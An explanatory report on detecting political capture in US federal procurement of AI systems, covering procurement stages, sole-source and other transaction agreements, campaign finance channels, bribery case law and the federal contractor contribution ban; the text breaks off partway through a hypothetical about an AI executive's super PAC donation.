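# Detecting political capture in government procurement of AI systems

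## How AI firms spend on politics and sell to the US government

In government procurement, public bodies buy goods and services from private suppliers. US federal agencies now buy artificial intelligence this way, and some of the companies that sell it, along with their executives and investors, also spend money on politics. Suppose the head of an AI firm gives money to a group that supports the president, and some months later a federal agency agrees to pay for the firm's models. An auditor, a journalist or a losing bidder may want to know whether the gift influenced the agreement. It can be hard to tell from outside whether the agency chose the best product or one it would have passed over without the gift.

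Political capture occurs when a firm's political activity causes a lasting shift in public decisions towards the firm's interest and away from the public's. Where it could occur depends on how an agency buys, who decides at each step, and how a firm's money enters politics.

### One purchase, from need to renewal

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) describes the usual sequence for a purchase. An agency works out what it needs, and a contracting officer, the career official with legal authority to sign a government contract, decides how to buy it. The president can also create a need, as President Trump did in June 2026 when he signed an executive order requiring rapid AI adoption across the government and, three days later, a similar memorandum for the national security agencies. The purchase then has to be funded. Lackey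 (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that money for most of military commands' AI tools comes from operations and maintenance budgets, where the tools compete with training and repairs. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells such tools and would gain from the extra funding the article calls for.

The person who finds the money may be a political appointee rather than a career civil servant. On 4 August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a one-page memo headed "Funding Palantir". Palantir sells data-analysis software to the military. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reported that Feinberg directed two senior officials to fund up to $243.9 million of the company's services through March 2027, but did not specify the products or the budget that would pay for them. Defense One's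 *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) noted that he also gave none of the reasons that the rules accept for buying without competition. An unnamed Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that such memos were routine and went out for other companies too, but would not name any.

The memo does not establish favoritism, which means treating one supplier better than the buying rules or the merits justify. Feinberg credited the software with exposing delays in munitions production, and the money may go through contracts Palantir already holds. Still, an appointee had named the supplier when an agency would normally have only described a need.

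The next step is the specification, a written account of what the product must do. Technical staff usually draft it, and the contracting officer chooses the type of contract, as the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) explains; the types differ in how much of the cost risk the supplier bears. If the agency requires a security approval that only one firm holds, or compatibility with software that only one firm makes, it may in effect choose the winner before anyone bids. Appointees rarely write specifications, but they can set the drafters' priorities and deadlines.

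For most contracts above $25,000, the agency then posts a solicitation on SAM.gov, the government's public site for contract notices. The solicitation lists the requirement, the deadline and how officials will compare offers. After the deadline, a team of technical, legal and contracting staff evaluates the offers. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, the office that needs the product reviews the proposals, and the contracting officer approves the final decision, according to CDC's *Contracting Process*.

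The official who picks the winning firm is called the source selection authority. Under *15.303 Responsibilities*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the main rulebook for federal buying), this is the contracting officer unless the head of the agency appoints someone else. The agency head can do so for a single purchase, so a political appointee who heads an agency can lawfully reassign one decision. Some departments routinely assign large decisions to more senior officials. Under the Commerce Department's *Subpart 1315.3*, the head of the operating unit picks the winner of any competitive negotiated purchase of $10 million or more, and may delegate the task to a manager who ranks above the contracting officer. The person who signs a large contract is therefore not always the person who chose the firm. The administration is rewriting the federal regulation, so these details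 may change.

Before the award, the agency must also find the winner "responsible", based on its finances, capacity and record of integrity. Rivals can protest to the agency itself, to the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit office) or to the Court of Federal Claims. Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can protest, so a citizen who suspects a political motive has no standing.

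After the award, agency staff monitor the work, pay the invoices and modify the contract. A modification within the original scope needs no new competition, so a contract can grow without rivals getting another chance to bid. Appointees can also intervene at this stage. *Contract Review of All Small Business Sole Source and Set-Aside Awards* (Department of War, 2026), a January memo from the Defense Secretary, addressed contracts that had gone to small businesses without full competition. The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department. The Secretary also labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk that year, after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models.

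When a contract's term ends, the agency can use any option it has to extend the contract, or start a new purchase. By then its staff may have built their work around the product. The law allows an agency to skip competition for a follow-on contract if only the original supplier can provide a highly specialised service, and years of using the product can help to create that condition.

### Kinds of agreement

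The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires federal agencies to use "full and open competition" by default, meaning that any responsible firm may bid. Agencies may limit competition under seven exceptions, including urgency, national security and the existence of only one capable supplier. A sole-source award goes to one firm without competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) puts spending under such exceptions at almost $278 billion in fiscal 2025, or 35% of all contract dollars. The share has stayed between 31% and 38% since fiscal 2015. Nearly three-quarters of the money spent under the seven exceptions was justified on the ground that only one firm could do the job. Because buying without competition is so common, it is weak evidence of political influence on its own.

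Officials must usually justify a sole-source award in writing, and the rank of the person who approves it rises with the price. A contracting officer can approve up to $900,000 alone. Above that, the agency's advocate for competition must approve the award, then at $20 million the head of the buying organisation, and at $90 million ($150 million in the Defense Department) the senior procurement executive. The agency head must personally approve any award made under the "public interest" exception and notify Congress at least 30 days beforehand. Agencies must publish most justifications, generally within 14 days of the award, so outsiders can read why officials wanted a particular firm.

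None of this applies to other transaction agreements, which are flexible agreements, often for prototypes, that are exempt from most procurement rules, including the 1984 act. Congress created them partly to attract technology companies that did not want the usual paperwork. If an agency held a competition for the prototype and the firm completes it successfully, the agency may buy the finished product from that firm without another competition. The Defense Department has used these agreements to buy from frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. In June 2025 it signed one with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains". HigherGov, a contract-data service, lists that agreement as openly competed.

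An agreement's ceiling is the most it may cost, while an obligation is money that the government has legally committed. The trade press reported the OpenAI agreement's $200 million ceiling, as in GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*, but at signing the department had obligated $1,999,998, or 1% of it. A month later the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, again with a ceiling of $200 million each. Firms with equal ceilings may sell different amounts, so a comparison of what firms gained from the government can give quite different results depending on whether it uses ceilings or obligations.

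Civilian agencies have mostly obtained frontier models through OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates discounts that every agency can use. GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that each agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Google and Anthropic struck similar deals, at prices as low as $0.47 an agency. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through the programme, covering some 3.4 million people. The three deals were due to expire at the end of September 2026. GSA and OpenAI agreed on a 27-month offer to follow, under which agencies pay by use, at half price, with no minimum spend.

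GSA credits its AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, a figure that depends heavily on what agencies would otherwise have bought. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, doubts that the deals are as good as they look. She argues, in a research paper and a webinar cited in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), that the real costs come later, once staff depend on the tools and the agency has lost its bargaining power. If she is right, a $1 sale may be worth far more to a firm than the recorded price.

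### How much the government buys

Federal agencies obligated a record $808 billion on unclassified contracts of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). The Defense Department accounted for 64.5% of it. Bloomberg Government projected a total above $1 trillion for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026).

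AI is a small part of this spending and is much more concentrated in defense. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found 1,743 new contracts that had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on them. Their potential value, if agencies used every option and order, was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department held 98.9% of that potential value, and Health and Human Services was second with $138 million.

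These figures are labeled "2026" but cover about two and a half years. The preceding batch, with $675 million in obligations, covered about 20 months, so the nearly elevenfold rise in the totals is closer to sevenfold per month. A keyword search also misses AI that an agency buys as part of a broader software contract, and it includes contracts in which AI is a minor item. Less than 8% of the potential value was committed money.

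Frontier firms are not the largest sellers in this market. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the suppliers that dominate by value. These are software companies, consultancies and research contractors that fit AI into government systems. The four $200 million ceilings of July 2025 total less than 1% of the $91.8 billion. But a frontier firm can also sell through another supplier's contract. When CDAO announced the July awards, it said military staff could already use many of the latest models through an Army system powered by the company Ask Sage and through other defense data platforms.

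### How the money enters politics

An executive may personally give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, and the campaign must itemise a donor's gifts once they total more than $200. A company may not give a candidate its own money, but it may sponsor a political action committee (PAC). The PAC collects voluntary contributions, mainly from managers and shareholders, and can typically give each candidate up to $5,000 per election.

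Large sums take other routes, such as super PACs and 501(c)(4) organisations. A super PAC may raise unlimited amounts for election spending that it makes independently of candidates, and it must name its donors. Individuals and companies can give to one, but federal contractors cannot. A 501(c)(4) organisation, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may spend on politics within limits and generally need not name its donors publicly. It can also give to a super PAC, in which case voters see the nonprofit's name but may never learn who supplied the money.

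Companies can also give money after a president has won. An inaugural fund pays for the ceremonies and parties around the swearing-in. Companies may give it any amount, and the committee must report its donors afterwards. Presidents also raise private money for their own projects, such as a presidential library or the White House ballroom that Trump announced in 2025, and election law does not require a public list of donors. These gifts are especially relevant to procurement because they come too late to affect the election, and the president who benefits appoints the people who run the agencies. A donor may, however, want only prestige or an invitation.

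In lobbying, by contrast, the firm pays its own advocates, and no politician has to receive anything. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) counted almost $92 million in AI-related revenue at registered lobbying firms in the first three quarters of 2025. That total excludes what Meta, Microsoft, Google and others spent on in-house lobbyists, but it includes fees for unrelated work, because a lobbying firm that lists several issues on one filing doesn't have to divide the fee among them.

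Much of the lobbying that Bloomberg Government describes concerned chip exports and state AI laws, and little of it concerned particular contracts. A looser export rule benefits a firm, but it is not a government purchase. When lobbyists do press for a sale, the public filing will show the agency they contacted and the issue they raised, but it need not name the official they spoke to.

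## Stating a claim that evidence can test

The claim that an AI firm "bought its contract" is too vague for payment or contract records to contradict. It could mean that the firm's chief executive got a meeting, that a better product lost, or that the agency paid too much. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others, so an investigator has to choose which one to test before collecting evidence.

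### The parts of a claim

A testable claim specifies a payment, the official or body it influenced, the decision that changed, and the period in which this happened. It also specifies what would have happened to the same contract or firm without the payment. Suppose an AI company's chief executive gives $5 million in March to a super PAC that supports the president. A testable claim would be that, because of the gift, a deputy secretary told an Army buying office to give the company a sole-source agreement in September, and that the office would otherwise have held an open competition.

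Records could contradict this claim. They could show that the office wrote its justification for a sole-source award in February, before the gift, or that the deputy secretary never contacted the office. They could also show that the office bought every earlier version of the software without competition, in which case it would probably have done so again. The claim should also specify whose money it was, because an executive may have personal reasons for giving, and the law treats a company and its executives differently.

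The investigator should set the period before looking at the records. Large firms and their executives make many payments, and agencies sign many agreements, so some payment will nearly always precede some award by a few months. The period should also run past the award, since a firm can promise money beforehand and pay it later.

### Five claims about what changed

| Claim | What it predicts that the others do not |
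|---|---|
| The payment bought access | Officials meet the firm more often or sooner, even if its sales and terms stay the same |
| It changed who won | A rival that would have won the contract loses it |
| It changed the price or terms | The same firm would have won anyway, but the agency pays more or gets less |
| It weakened oversight | Officials treat a fault in the firm's work more leniently than the same fault elsewhere |
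| Officials punished a firm for not paying or for opposing them | The firm loses business or approvals it would otherwise have had, even if no rival paid |

More than one of these can be true of the same contract, but access often leads to nothing further. In the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), Virginia's governor and his wife had accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from Jonnie Williams, whose company wanted state universities to study its nutritional supplement. The governor introduced Williams to the state's health secretary, who doubted the science and did not help. After a later meeting, an aide sent Williams a "polite blow-off" email. Counting meetings would have shown that the gifts had an effect, even though they led to no university studies.

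Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2022), in *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*, describe donations as an "entry ticket" to politicians and their networks. They expect donations to either party to help, because even members of Congress in the minority can put pressure on agencies. They cite earlier interviews in which an official described how a bidder asks a senator for support and the agency then receives a letter asking it to give the firm "all the fair treatment". Such a letter is evidence of access, but showing favoritism also requires evidence that staff then treated the bidder better than its offer deserved.

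The same authors describe what a politician who wanted to reward a donor would do at each stage of a purchase. Before bidding, the politician would seek a specification narrow enough to favour the donor. During evaluation, he or she would press contracting officers to judge the donor's bid generously, and after the award would seek lenient quality checks or contract changes in the donor's favour. An investigator can therefore look mainly in the specification and the scoring for signs that favouritism changed the winner. Signs that it changed the terms may appear only in later contract modifications, and the terms can change even when the firm never had a rival.

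The recent AI deals fit some of these claims better than others. The Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI the same $200 million ceiling in 2025, so no payment by one of them won it a higher ceiling than the others. A payment could still have affected how much the department later committed to each firm, or whether a fifth company missed out. A claim that agencies overpaid for ChatGPT would fail for the $1 deal of August 2025, but it could apply to the pay-by-use offer that followed.

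An investigator who only compares donors with non-donors cannot easily tell whether officials rewarded the donors or punished the other firms. Suppose donors win 30% of their bids and other firms win 20%. If both groups would have won 20% without political influence, officials rewarded the donors. If both would have won 30%, officials punished the other firms, and the donors paid only for normal treatment. Each group's win rate before the donations, or under a previous administration, may help show which happened.

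The claim that the Defense Secretary labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk to punish it for its politics is hard to test, because the company was also in a dispute with the department over terms of use. It would help to compare Anthropic with a supplier that imposed similar limits but had not opposed the administration, though there may be no such supplier.

### Carpenter's standard for capture

A claim of political capture asserts more than any of these five. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Their definition also applies to procurement. Because it requires a repeated pattern, one contract can be a case of favoritism but cannot establish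 capture.

They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- give a defeasible account of the public interest;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, in a way that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An account of the public interest is defeasible if facts or arguments could defeat it. "The Pentagon should buy what is best for the country" is not defeasible, because almost any purchase could satisfy it. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. For an ordinary AI contract, the obvious benchmark is the 1984 act's default of open competition. The act does not cover other transaction agreements, so for those the investigator would need a different benchmark, such as Congress's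 aim of attracting technology companies. A critic could reply that the public also gains from adopting AI quickly or from keeping several suppliers in business, and the investigator would have to revise the account if that argument succeeds.

Deputy Secretary Feinberg's "Funding Palantir" memo is a good test case for whether policy shifted. It gave no legal reason for skipping competition, so it looks like a departure from the act's default. But it would not show a shift in Palantir's favour if the Pentagon routinely issues such memos, as one official claimed, and does so whatever a company's politics. Finding that the money was badly spent would not be enough to show capture either. Carpenter points out that inefficient regulation is not in itself capture, and an agency can waste money on AI by misjudging what it needs.

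According to Carpenter and Moss, action and intent is the requirement that people who allege capture skip most often. Some rely on evidence that the industry benefited, but it could have benefited by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a good policy. The economist Roger Noll, whom they quote, warned that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. The warning applies even more strongly to procurement, because every award has a winner.

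Other claims of capture rely on motive. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the new regulator would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it records only what one interested observer expected. Similarly, an email in which an AI executive hoped that a donation would help with the Pentagon would be good evidence of intent, but it would not show that the donation had any effect. The intent must also concern the purchase in question. An executive who funds candidates to stop state AI laws wants to influence policy, but is not necessarily trying to influence a purchase.

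Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because firms seldom leave proof of intent, but they consider false accusations of capture more common. They think US airline regulation before the 1980s comes closest to meeting the standard, yet even there they find proof of industry action and intent elusive. Their standard is reasonable for declaring an agency captured, but an auditor needs much less evidence to decide whether to reopen a contract.

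The standard also fits the punishment claim badly. If officials demand money and a firm pays out of fear, the firm was not trying to change policy in its favour. The officials may have abused their power without any capture.

### What criminal law requires

Prosecutors have to prove something narrower than capture. Bribery law centres on the quid pro quo, an exchange of something of value for official action. For campaign contributions, the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCormick v. United States* (1991). Robert McCormick, a West Virginia legislator, told a lobbyist for foreign-trained doctors that his campaign was expensive and that he had heard nothing from the doctors. They sent cash. The next spring he sponsored a bill that let experienced doctors practise without passing the state's exams, and two weeks after it became law he received more cash.

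The Court reversed McCormick's jury conviction for extortion. It held that taking a contribution in this way is a crime only if the official gives an "explicit promise or undertaking" in return. The Court reasoned that legislators constantly raise money from people whose interests they support, so acting for a donor shortly before or after a gift does not by itself prove the crime. It added that contributions obtained through force or fear can also be illegal, which is relevant when a firm pays to avoid punishment.

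In *McDonnell*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited what counts as the "official act" that an official exchanges for a bribe. Arranging a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official is not enough by itself. The official must decide or act on a specific matter, or agree to do so. Pressing another official to act can also qualify. An appointee who took money to introduce an AI executive to a buying office would therefore probably not commit bribery, but one who took money and agreed to press the office to choose the firm might.

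In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal statute forbids state and local officials to take bribes but not gratuities, which are rewards for past acts without an earlier agreement. The city of Portage, Indiana, had bought five trash trucks for about $1.1 million, and the following year the dealer paid the mayor, James Snyder, $13,000, which he said was for consulting. Federal officials are forbidden to take either, and face up to 15 years in prison for a bribe and up to two for an illegal gratuity. A Pentagon official who accepted a personal reward after awarding an AI contract could therefore commit a crime without having promised anything beforehand.

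The law is less settled for gifts that are neither personal rewards nor campaign contributions, such as money for an inaugural fund or the White House ballroom. *McCormick* left open whether its rule covers other payments. *Explicit, Express, and Everything in Between* (2011), a law journal article, reported that three federal appeals courts had limited the rule to campaign contributions and applied a different standard to other bribes.

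Quid pro quo corruption and its appearance are also the only grounds on which Congress may restrict campaign finance. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices repeated this rule in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), when they struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The FEC, which enforces federal campaign law, notes in a summary that the Court has rejected "undue influence" as a ground for such limits. So proof that donors get better access to officials would not by itself justify a cap on donations.

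### Effects without crimes, and crimes without effects

A payment can affect who wins contracts without anyone breaking the law. Suppose officials listen slightly more favorably to a hundred donors, which helps the donors win a few more contracts. Researchers could detect the difference across thousands of awards, yet there may be no promise for a prosecutor to find in any single case. Fazekas and colleagues count such treatment as favoritism, even when it is legal, if it bends the principles of fair procurement to benefit a closed group.

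A bribe can also leave no statistical trace. In *Evans v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the offence is complete once the official takes payment in return for agreeing to act, even if the official never keeps the promise. The firm might also have won on merit without the bribe. Even if the bribe did change the winner, that single award would be less than 0.06% of the 1,743 AI contracts that Denford, Dawson and Desouza counted, far too small a share to move an average.

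Convictions are a poor measure of how often such bargains happen. In 2022, a jury found the Cincinnati councilman P.G. Sittenfeld guilty of bribery and attempted extortion over $20,000 he took in an undercover operation. President Trump later pardoned him. Bloomberg Law's *Pardoned Ex-Cincinnati Councilman Gets Supreme Court Break* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court then overturned the judgment so that a lower court could consider the prosecutors' request to dismiss the case.

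### Innocent explanations

Donors may win more contracts than other firms even if officials ignore donations. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) notes that many studies have found agency decisions that match an industry's wishes, but few have ruled out other explanations for the match. Officials may be representing constituents, giving reasonable weight to real differences between firms, or pursuing a public interest that happens to coincide with the industry's. A confounder is a factor that affects both donations and contracts, and so can make donations appear to influence contracts even when they don't.

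Product quality is the most obvious alternative explanation for why companies whose executives donate win more contracts. A company with an excellent model earns more, so its executives have more to give, and it also deserves to win more often. Quality becomes a more likely explanation if evaluators who didn't know about the donations ranked its product first, or if private customers with similar needs chose it too. Company size has a similar effect. A large firm has more executives who might donate, and it can afford to bid on more contracts and meet more of the government's requirements. Its total sales will be high for that reason alone, so the share of bids it wins is more informative.

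Shared ideology is harder to rule out. A founder who wants a stronger military may donate to candidates who agree and also build software for the armed forces. If those candidates win, they will probably spend more on such software, and the founder's company will gain even if nobody traded donations for contracts. Its sales may then fall when the other party takes office, as they would if the donations had secured the contracts. The best comparison is with firms that hold the same views and sell similar products but did not donate.

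Some companies make political donations because they already hold contracts. Depending on government revenue gives them more reason to want political allies in Washington, so their donations may rise after their sales do. Checking whether the donations or the contracts came first helps show which led to the other, but it isn't conclusive, because a firm that expects to win an award can start donating before the agency announces it.

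Security clearances can also explain why the same few firms keep winning. A company needs a clearance to do classified work, and many AI start-ups do not have one. But an appointee may have had the requirement added to the specification to favor a donor, because only the donor could meet it. An investigator who compared only firms with clearances would then miss the favoritism. To distinguish the two explanations, the investigator can check whether the buying office needed cleared suppliers before the donor took an interest in the contract, and whether the work really involves classified data.

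## Checking payments against pay-to-play rules

A pay-to-play rule bars or limits political payments by people and companies that hold or seek government business. Someone can break such a rule without making a deal or changing any decision, so an investigator can often check a payment from public records. However, the result is weak evidence of whether the payment influenced the contract.

Congress passed the main federal rule in 1940. The current version, *Contributions by Government contractors* in the U.S. Code, bars anyone who enters into a federal contract from making or promising a political contribution while negotiating or performing it. It also bars anyone from knowingly asking a contractor for one. The FEC regulation *Federal Contractors*, in the eCFR, adds definitions. An investigator can draw five questions from the two texts, to be answered in order.

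| Question | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The contractor, directly or indirectly | Its officers, employees and shareholders, from their own assets; its PAC |
| Is the payer a federal contractor? | It supplies goods, personal services or property to a federal agency, at least partly for money that Congress appropriated | It contracts only with a state or a private company |
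| When did it pay? | From the start of negotiations or the request for proposals, whichever came first, until the work or the talks end, whichever is later | Before or after that period |
| Who received the money? | A candidate, party or political committee, or anyone else who takes it for a political purpose | Candidates and committees in state and local elections |
| For what use? | Any political purpose connected with federal elections | Purposes that are not political |

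Checking a payment requires the payer's exact legal name, because the ban covers gifts from a company's funds but not from its chief executive's personal money. A company cannot avoid the ban by reimbursing an executive, since indirect gifts are also banned. An individual who is personally a contractor, such as a consultant, may not give even from private savings, although the consultant's spouse may give.

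There is no minimum contract value, so a $1 sale of ChatGPT to an agency could make the seller a federal contractor, just as a $200 million agreement could. But the contract must be with the federal government itself. An AI firm whose models reach soldiers only through another supplier's platform probably doesn't become a contractor that way.

Timing is often the hardest fact to establish. An investigator can usually find the date of a public solicitation, but a sole-source purchase may begin with a private conversation. The restricted period can also last for years, because the regulation counts every contract modification as a contract. A promise made during that period breaks the law even if the money arrives later.

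The recipient may hold separate accounts for federal and state elections. The federal contractor r4 Technologies gave money to the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association in 2025. A company spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the association had mistakenly put the money in an account it could use for federal elections, and had since moved it (*Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*, 2025).

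### Whether other transaction agreements count

Neither the statute nor the regulation mentions other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon has used with frontier AI firms. A firm that wanted to donate could argue that these agreements are not contracts, because the law that authorises them for defense research describes them as transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants". The FEC's regulation also gives "procurement" as its first example of a contract, and most procurement rules don't apply to these agreements. Because a knowing breach of the ban can be a crime, a court might resolve any doubt in the firm's favour.

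The opposing argument starts with the ban's wording, which covers "any contract". The regulation lists what a contract "includes", so the list need not be complete. It names written contracts for furnishing personal property, meaning property other than land and buildings. A company does much the same thing when it signs a binding agreement to deliver a prototype for appropriated money. The risk that the ban addresses is also at least as great with these agreements, since officials who use them have fewer rules to follow.

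The second reading seems better for an agreement that buys a working product. It is weaker where the firm mainly does research or provides access to a model on its own servers, since such access is not obviously property or a personal service. The FEC could settle the matter in an advisory opinion, but it lost the power to issue them in May 2025, a month before the Pentagon signed its agreement with OpenAI. In the meantime, an investigator should also look for an ordinary contract, because one is enough to bring the firm under the ban, even if it is unrelated to the award that raised suspicion.

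### Why the courts upheld the ban

In 2011 three individual contractors challenged the ban as a violation of free speech and equal protection. One was Wendy Wagner, a law professor whom a federal agency had hired to write a report. The other two had retired from the US Agency for International Development and returned under contract to do similar work. Wagner and one of the retirees finished their contracts before the ruling. The other retiree, Jan Miller, was then the only remaining challenger, and he wanted to give to federal candidates and parties.

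In *Wagner v. Federal Election Commission*, all eleven judges who heard the case at the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban. Garland (2015), writing for the court, accepted two justifications. The ban helps to prevent quid pro quo corruption and its appearance, and it protects a system in which officials choose people on merit, which includes protecting contractors from officials who demand money. Garland cited a consultant who told the Senate's Watergate investigators that he had been made to feel his future contracts depended on giving to the president's re-election campaign.

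The challengers replied that competitive bidding had since made most contracting immune to politics. Garland pointed out that contracting officers rely on the buying agency's account of what it needs, which may include input from political appointees. He also cited Representative Randy Cunningham, who admitted pressing Defense Department staff to award contracts. The court relied largely on a history of such scandals, which shows that people do trade money for contracts but not how often.

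Miller then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *Miller Cert Petition with Appendices* (2015) objected that an individual contractor may not donate at all, while a corporate contractor may run a PAC and its officers and shareholders may give freely. The appeals court had already answered that Congress may ban the conduct most likely to corrupt without banning everything similar. It also said that the ban ends with the contract and leaves contractors free to take part in politics in other ways. The Supreme Court declined the case in January 2016, according to the FEC. Miller's complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but Congress could resolve it either by extending the ban to executives or by repealing it.

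The ruling is narrower than its language suggests, because the challengers did not dispute the ban as it applies to companies or to super PAC gifts, and the court decided neither question. The FEC applies the ban to super PACs, but a company that contested a fine could argue that a gift to a group acting independently of candidates cannot be part of a corrupt exchange. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on party spending, *National Republican Senatorial Committee*, did not concern contractors, but its strict focus on quid pro quo corruption makes Garland's second justification, which is specific to people who work for the government, more important.

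### Legal routes around the ban

The widest gap in the rules is for donations by executives. The founder of an AI company may be able to give a super PAC more than the company could sensibly spend, and an official who wants to please the company will know about the founder's donation.

A corporate group can also make political donations through one company and sell to the government through another. In October 2012, Chevron Corporation gave $2.5 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports House Republicans, while its subsidiary Chevron U.S.A. held federal contracts. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2014) applied a test under which a parent may give to a super PAC if the contractor subsidiary is a separate and distinct legal entity and the parent has enough revenue from other sources to cover the gift.

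FEC commissioners voted 5–1 to find no reason to believe that either of two Chevron companies had broken the law (*Certification*, 2014). The companies shared a street address and possibly a chief executive, but they were separately incorporated and managed and had mostly different directors and officers. The group's revenue exceeded $230 billion.

The case also shows why search results from contract databases need checking. A search of the government's spending site had returned 140 entries for "Chevron Corporation". Chevron found that 51 belonged to other companies, including one that makes chevron-shaped insignia. The other 89 came from 16 contracts. Chevron located nine of these contracts and said that five were in affiliates' names and four had named the parent company by mistake.

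In its *Petition for Rulemaking to Revise 11 C.F.R. § 115*, Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, asked the FEC to treat a corporate family as one contractor. It argues that other regulators look at common ownership, shared directors or officers, central control and how much the companies depend on each other. Chevron would have had much more difficulty with that test because it wholly owned its subsidiary through a chain of holding companies. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that Connecticut's elections agency and the mayor of Philadelphia had rejected Chevron's reasoning.

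AI companies are well placed to pass the Chevron test. The Pentagon signed its June 2025 agreement with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a subsidiary, while the parent company earns money from millions of private subscribers. If the FEC accepted that the two were separate, the parent could probably give to a super PAC without breaking the ban.

A contractor can also use a third route, giving money through a 501(c)(4) organisation. The statute bars gifts to "any person for any political purpose", so a contractor that tells a nonprofit to pass its money to a super PAC breaks the law. Holman made the same point about earmarked money in the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors*. But the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and without a record of the contractor's instructions the FEC may have no evidence to act on.

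The article's older example is Koch Industries. Its subsidiary Georgia-Pacific received over $50 million in 2011 and 2012 to supply toilet paper to the Defense Department, while Koch put $274 million through nonprofits to influence the 2012 elections, according to Public Citizen. Two of the nonprofits later paid $190,000 in fines, but for failing to report their election activity properly. The example shows how much money can move through nonprofits, but it doesn't show that any of it was meant to help Georgia-Pacific sell to the Defense Department.

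Donations to inaugural funds and the White House ballroom are similarly hard to classify, because they don't pay for an election campaign. Large contractors such as Boeing have openly given to inaugural funds.

### Stricter rules in finance and the states

More than 20 states and hundreds of localities have pay-to-play laws, according to the National Law Review's *Circuit Court Upholds Federal Contractor Contribution Ban*. Some of these laws cover executives and some cover gifts made before negotiations began, while two rules for the finance industry cover both.

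Rule G-37 covers firms that help state and local governments sell bonds. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB), which sets standards for the industry, wrote the rule after concern that firms were donating to officials who chose among them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it in 1994. If a firm or one of its municipal finance professionals gives more than a small amount to such an official, the firm generally cannot do negotiated bond business with that government for two years.

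The SEC extended the idea to investment advisers in 2010 with Rule 206(4)-5. The rule as adopted bars an adviser from being paid to manage a government's money, such as a public pension fund, for two years after a covered gift. A gift is covered if it comes from the firm, an executive officer or an employee who seeks government clients, and goes to someone who holds or seeks an office that can influence the choice of adviser or appoint someone who can. Each donor may still give up to $350 per election to a candidate he or she can vote for, and $150 to any other candidate.

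Unlike the federal contractor ban, these rules count an executive's gift, even if the firm was not considering a contract at the time. Nobody has to show intent. The main penalty is lost business, so it grows with the value of the work.

Connecticut's governor, John Rowland, resigned in 2004 amid accusations that he had taken more than $100,000 in gifts and services from state contractors in exchange for help with contracts. He later pleaded guilty to federal charges. After the scandal, the state passed a 2005 law that bars political gifts from contractors, from principals such as their directors and senior executives, and from those people's spouses and dependent children. A federal appeals court upheld the contractor ban.

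New Jersey's law followed an inquiry into a $392 million contract for a failed vehicle-inspection project. Garland recounts that the contract had gone to a firm that made extensive campaign contributions. As first enacted, the law barred state agencies from awarding contracts above $17,500 to firms that had given more than $300 to a candidate for governor, or to a state or county party, in the previous 18 months. The state loosened its rules in 2023.

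### A two-year ban applied to an AI executive

Suppose that on 1 September 2025 the president of an AI company gives $10 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports the US president. Federal law allows this donation. Under a federal version of the SEC's rule, the donor would be a covered executive, and the US president would be a covered official because he appoints the people who run the agencies.

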